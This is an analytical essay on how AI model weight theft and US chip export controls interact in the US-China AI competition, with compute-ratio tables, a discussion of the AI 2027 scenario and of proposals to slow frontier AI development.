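A state has to make, buy or smuggle chips because, like uranium, they cannot be copied from a file. The Soviet Union relied on captured and imported uranium until its own mines caught up, much as China relies on foreign-made chips for about half the computing power in the country. Low-grade ore could replace high-grade ore if enough people mined it, and many slower chips can similarly replace fast ones, though more easily for inference than for training.

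The comparison with the Soviet Union makes China's position look worse than it is. In 1945 the Soviet Union had almost no uranium, while China already has far more chips than it would need to run 10,000 agents. A chip can also run a stolen model one week and train another model the next, whereas uranium used in a bomb is unavailable for anything else.

Stealing a design also did not reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needed, whereas stealing weights saves the thief the scarce chip time needed for training.

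In one respect, the nuclear comparison makes the thief's position look better than it is. A country needs only a few bombs to change how others treat it. The United States had nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to Carnegie Corporation. Limited capacity can also be enough for a small cyber unit with a stolen model, as a few thousand centrifuges were for Pakistan. But a government that wants a stolen model in every office needs more chips for every additional user, just as a country needs many more centrifuges to fuel nuclear power plants than to build a bomb.

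Atomic bombs also became outdated more slowly than AI models do, and a copy of the 1945 design was still a devastating weapon in 1949. Soviet computers are a closer match for AI, because their makers were copying machines that IBM was about to replace. Copying weights takes hours instead of years, but the developer still moves on to the next model.

Making chips is also much harder than mining uranium. Like casting turbine blades, it depends on tacit knowledge, and East Germany could not mass-produce the one-megabit chip even with stolen documents and samples. So for someone who steals model weights, the difficulty that slowed earlier copiers is mostly in making the chips to run them, rather than in reproducing the weights. China's current chipmaking has the same weak points, in lithography and stacked memory.

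Weak industry is not necessarily a lasting obstacle to using stolen designs. Groves expected it to delay a Soviet atomic bomb by 15 to 20 years, but the Soviet Union built one in four, partly because it found uranium outside the supplies that the United States and Britain had bought up. Chinese jet engines took more than thirty years. The Soviet Union probably moved faster because it was short of ore, which it could get by seizing stocks and sending prisoners to dig, while reliable turbine blades took decades of practice. Chips are more like the blades, but China can smuggle or rent chips, which it could not do with the skill of casting a blade.

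## How laboratory security and chip controls affect each other

How much China gains from a stolen model depends on how good the model is and how many copies China can run. Better laboratory security would limit China to its own, weaker models, and tighter chip controls would reduce the number of copies. A simple calculation shows how much each measure helps when the other fails.

### Four combinations of security and controls

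Suppose a country's usable AI work is the number of model copies it can run, multiplied by the quality of each copy. If a copy takes the same chip time in both countries, then

Chinese work ÷ American work = (Chinese compute ÷ American compute) × (Chinese quality ÷ American quality).

The compute ratios come from *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note on American technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group. It compares the AI chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Rhodium tested two policies.

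Under a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms keep renting American chips but steers the business to the large American cloud companies. The ratio of American to Chinese compute peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China greatly expands its own chipmaking.

Under strict enforcement, Washington restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The lead doubles from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead reaches 17 times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but shrinks to 5 times if Chinese chipmaking grows fast.

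Rhodium says either policy makes sense only if Washington closes the smuggling routes and ends unregulated renting, so the transactional policy it describes is not the loosest possible. It thinks a muddled mix of the two is most likely.

Other estimates of the lead are similar. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's totals imply about 5 times at the end of 2025, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, puts it at 9 times. Larger ratios usually compare the chips each side gets in one year. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that American companies would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones in 2026 if the United States banned all exports and nobody smuggled. If smugglers diverted 4% of American production, the ratio would fall below 12. The effect is large because 4% of American production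 is about 1.6 times what IFP expected China to make itself.

Quality is harder to quantify. By the formula Ho and colleagues fitted, a model half a year behind the frontier can complete tasks about a third as long as the best model can. The table therefore counts a copy of China's own best model as a third of a copy of the best American one. This discount is crude, because a weaker model does many jobs just as well and cannot do others at all. It doesn't apply after a theft, because both countries then run the same model.

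| Chinese work as a share of American work | Secure weights, loose controls | Secure weights, tight controls | Stolen weights, loose controls | Stolen weights, tight controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 4.8% | 2.8% | 14% | 8.3% |
| 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 6.7% | 2.0% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 2030, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking | 11% | 6.7% | 33% | 20% |

In this model, tight chip controls in 2027 deny China work worth 2 percentage points if the weights are secure and 6 points if China has stolen them. Theft triples the value of the controls because every chip China lacks would have run a better AI system. The argument that theft makes the controls pointless implies that their value would instead fall to zero.

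That overstates the case, because tight controls also slow the training of China's own models, and a theft cancels that effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would lower the quality weight to about a fifth. With secure weights, tight controls would then hold China to 1.6% of American work and deny it 3.2 points. After a theft, they deny it 6 points, which is still nearly twice as much.

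Security is likewise worth more when the controls are loose. In 2027 a theft adds about 9.5 percentage points to China's share under loose controls and 5.5 under tight ones. China's share that year is 4.8% with secure weights and loose controls and 8.3% with stolen weights and tight controls, so the United States would do better with security alone than with tight controls alone. In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, the two options are about equal. But the United States can tighten a chip rule within weeks, while RAND estimated in 2024 that developing defences against the most capable states might take five years.

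### Where the simple model goes wrong

The figures in the table are for the day of the theft. If China steals one model a year and its own laboratories stay six months behind, its usable work over the year is about 40% higher than without theft, rather than three times as high. With a theft every six months, it is about 80% higher.

The model also assumes that a copy of the American model takes no more chip time than a copy of China's own. If the stolen model takes ten times as much, a chip running it does only 30% as much work as a chip running the Chinese model. China would then use the stolen model only for jobs its own models cannot do. This is why Ord argued that as inference grows, securing weights matters less and chips matter more.

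If only the best model can do a job, China cannot do it before a theft, however many chips it has. After a theft, its chips limit how often it can do the job. A cyber unit that needs only 300 chips would then have both the model and enough chips. If the controls had kept China from training such a model itself, the theft makes them worth less to the United States.

Loose controls may also help a thief less than the table suggests. Under Rhodium's transactional policy, much of the extra compute would be in American companies' data centres, where a Chinese company would be unwise to load stolen weights. But the company could still move its ordinary work there and use its chips at home for the stolen model.

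Finally, the ratios describe whole countries. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. At the end of 2025, China had an estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI and Anthropic were using together. If the Chinese government gave all of them to one project, no single American laboratory would match it. But China would have to shut down the AI services that hundreds of millions of its people use, so partial pooling is more realistic.

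### Whether insecure laboratories waste the controls

In the LessWrong post *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that the United States should not let its laboratories develop more advanced AI until they can keep state hackers out. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, and Harjas reasons that a state could do far more. In Harjas's view, the theft of an AI system that does research better than humans would erase the American advantage.

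Getting into employee accounts is not the same as copying the weights, but the general point about security is sound. The conclusion holds if the American advantage consists of better models, but several defenders of chip controls think it consists mostly of compute. Parrack describes the real American edge as nine times the compute, not a few months of research. CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can train the best systems, deploy them widely and run the experiments that lead to more efficient models, and that these advantages reinforce one another. Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. If the lead in models is only half a year, theft removes the smaller of the two advantages.

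One good objection to counting compute this way is that someone still has to make the parts, build the factories and train the engineers before AI becomes military or economic strength, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay on the rhetoric of an AI race, points out. China might use a weaker model in more factories and hospitals than the United States does. Chatham House also expects the benefits to go to whoever spreads AI through its economy fastest. Its preferred policy combines limits on training compute, limits on what users may ask a model to do, and checks on who uses it through the cloud, because a rival would find it hard to evade all three at once. But a thief who runs the weights on its own machines escapes the last two, so only the limits on compute would still constrain it.

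Spending on security also does not come at the expense of chip controls. Nvidia and its customers pay most of the cost of the controls, while laboratories pay for security. Gekker and colleagues propose public money for security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially, and Congress could provide it without changing any chip rules.

### Whether controls encourage theft

A country that cannot train a frontier model has an obvious reason to steal one. The article in The Cipher Brief came close to making this argument when it described theft as a way for China to make up for its shortage of chips. If tight controls provoke thefts that would not otherwise happen, they could do the United States more harm than good.

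In the simple model, tight chip controls make stolen weights a bigger improvement over China's own models but reduce the total work they add. If tight controls push Chinese models nine months behind, stolen weights multiply China's usable work by about five, compared with three under loose controls. But China has fewer chips to run the stolen model on, so it adds 6.7 points of work in 2027, compared with 9.5 under loose controls.

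The stronger reply is that states hardly need more incentive to steal weights. Renting the chips for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations costs around $139 million, and a successful thief also avoids paying for the experiments behind the model. An intelligence operation probably costs much less. None of the reasons Lohn gave for China's growing motive, such as the tactical value of the best models, depends on a chip shortage. China also spied on jet engine makers while it could buy foreign engines. There is little evidence on whether chip controls have led to more attempted thefts from AI laboratories.

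China's incentive for sabotage may be the greater concern for Washington. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they believed American companies were close to AI that matches people at most work. Beijing could see a very large American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out. By this reasoning, the combination of secure weights and tight controls is the most favourable to the United States in the table but also the most provocative. In any of the four cases, the United States would need a strategy for deterring states from theft or sabotage, which is Gekker and colleagues' top priority.

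### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's development of its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group calls him the leading voice on this side of the debate. An Asia Society analysis of American technology policy also lists faster Chinese self-reliance among the risks that critics see in broad controls.

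The case most favorable to this argument is one where strict enforcement leads China to expand chipmaking fast and a transactional policy keeps the expansion slow. By Rhodium's numbers, the American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy. With strict enforcement, the United States would have given up years of sales without gaining a larger lead in 2030, and China would have a stronger chip industry than under the transactional policy. Until then, strict enforcement would still have given the larger lead, 12 times instead of 7 in 2027.

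That outcome requires American policy to determine how fast Chinese chipmaking grows, which IFP doubts for two reasons. Huawei could not sell many more chips even if it had more customers, because it cannot make them fast enough. And Beijing can create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington lets American companies sell. Since IFP wrote this in October 2025, Beijing has kept Chinese companies from buying more than a few H200s, as one would expect from IFP's argument, and so has kept them from becoming dependent on those chips.

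IFP was less accurate about Huawei's output. Its highest forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, counting a B300 as nearly four H100s, as IFP's own comparison implies. Epoch AI now expects the equivalent of 880,000, partly because Huawei found a use for chips with slower memory. Chinese companies adapt to shortages, and the controls probably prompted some of this. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told senators that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

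Huang's argument for selling chips does not apply equally to the machines that make them. For the long term, IFP recommends barring China from buying the lithography tools it uses for AI chips. Rhodium found that, under strict enforcement, Chinese chipmaking affects the 2030 ratio more than any other factor. If that is right, selling chips while blocking the machines is at least a coherent compromise.

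### AI 2027 as a worked forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, depicts China stealing an American company's model weights while short of compute. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain (both fictional). The Chinese government pools its laboratories' work and gives the joint project almost half of the country's compute. Its intelligence agencies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

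The thieves wait until February 2027 to take Agent-2, a model that has already tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. They use an insider's credentials to copy 1/25 of the weights from each of 25 servers in under two hours. By March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a better programmer, but they only quadruple the speed of its algorithmic progress because its researchers are short of compute for experiments. By September, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and its algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast as it would be without AI. In October, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

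The theft therefore cuts the gap from six months to two. But two months at 50 times the normal speed is more than eight years of ordinary progress, so the gap in ability could be much larger than before. The scenario also shows why national ratios can mislead. OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 6%, which is half of China's share, so OpenBrain has only about three times as much as its rival. In one of the two endings, the White House makes other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share to 50%.

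Several of the scenario's starting assumptions have held up well. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, and Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind. The scenario's dates are less certain. At publication, the group behind it thought AI would probably develop somewhat more slowly than in the story. In late 2025 Kokotajlo gave a rough forecast of around 2030, with wide uncertainty, and in early 2026 the group judged that progress in 2025 had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Forecasts have since moved earlier again. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) cites the group's latest update as a sign that powerful AI may arrive sooner than people had thought.

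The forecast is a scenario, and different numbers would change its outcome. China steals weights only once in it. DeepCent would have stayed closer to the leader if thefts had happened every few months, and would have gained less from a single theft of an earlier model.

### If AI does the research

Once AI models do most of the work of AI research, running copies of a model becomes a way to make the next one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a simple example that already works, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind started with a weak model and strengthened it by having it search thousands of possible continuations before each move. Two strengthened copies played each other 25,000 times. DeepMind then trained a new model to choose the strengthened version's moves without searching, and repeated the cycle. A thief who stole any model in such a series could continue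 the cycle from there, as fast as its chips allowed.

The formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic's progress (labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45) gives an idea of that speed. If AI supplies all the labour, labour is the number of copies times their quality, and the number of copies is proportional to compute. The formula then becomes

software progress ∝ (compute × quality)^0.55 × compute^0.45 = compute × quality^0.55.

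The two exponents on compute add up to one, so a laboratory with a twelfth of the compute progresses a twelfth as fast. With equal numbers of human researchers, it would progress a third as fast, because human researchers' thinking does not use compute.

| Chinese research speed as a share of American speed | Equal human labour | AI labour, secure weights | AI labour, stolen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
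| Loose controls (7 times the compute) | 42% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Tight controls (12 times) | 33% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Automation therefore makes chips much more important to the race between the two countries. A theft speeds up Chinese research by about 1.8 times until American laboratories produce a better model, but leaves it far slower than American research. China would catch up on the day of the theft and then fall behind faster than it does now, which is the best answer to Harjas's claim that a stolen researcher would erase the American lead.

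If American laboratories worked at 50 times the normal speed, as in *AI 2027*, a Chinese project working at a twelfth of that speed would still make about four years of normal progress each year. It would fall further behind, but it would soon have systems more capable than any that exist today. Anyone who fears what China could do with such a system, or an accident involving it, therefore has good reason to fear weight theft however large the compute gap is.

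The formula is also a guess that nobody has tested under these conditions. If the easy improvements run out, the leader slows down and the follower catches up. If AI researchers find ways to learn more from smaller experiments, compute matters less than the formula implies. The earliest automated researchers may also need so much inference that they cost more than people, as Ord suggested of the first human-level systems. In that case, a thief with few chips could not run enough of them to gain much.

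### Slowing down without losing the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) put chip controls at the centre of a plan to slow AI development. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

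Amodei adds a condition that Bauschard's essay calls "the China clause". Under this condition, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Anything that slows China therefore gives American laboratories more room to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay asked Washington to refuse to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and again urged talks with China alongside export controls. ChinaTalk quotes him saying in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, that controls had become "even more existentially important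 than they were a week ago".

A lead of six or nine months would allow a slowdown of the same length, which is less than the one or two years Amodei hopes for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, if China refused, American laboratories would go as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down.

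Others think the United States has more room to slow down than its lead in months implies. Parrack argues that pacing may slow it little or not at all overall, because it can increasingly turn its compute into AI researchers. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would cost perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. That estimate covers measures such as testing and safety rules, not a long pause.

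The answer also depends on where Chinese progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the progress China makes with its own chips, people and data from the progress it gets from the United States through smuggled compute, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If most of it comes from the United States, Chinese laboratories would slow down when American ones did, and the American lead would last through much more than six months of slowing. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it probably matters a good deal and is relatively easy to stop.

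Weight theft would harm Amodei's plan more than it would harm a strategy of racing, because it would immediately erase the lead that allows time for caution. A stolen model would also be more valuable during a slowdown, because it would stay close to the frontier for longer. The plan therefore depends on security as much as on chips, and Anthropic admits that it cannot stop the most capable state attackers. A slowdown would at least give the laboratories time to improve their defences.

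China has little reason to help with a plan built this way. Stan reports that its commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Xiao's point is a fair warning about motive, but it does not affect whether the argument is right.

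In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib therefore proposes a slowdown that binds both countries, and would threaten to restrict trade to get China to negotiate. If that trade includes chips, the threat would become stronger as AI takes over research, because China's progress would then depend almost entirely on compute, whether or not it had stolen an American model.
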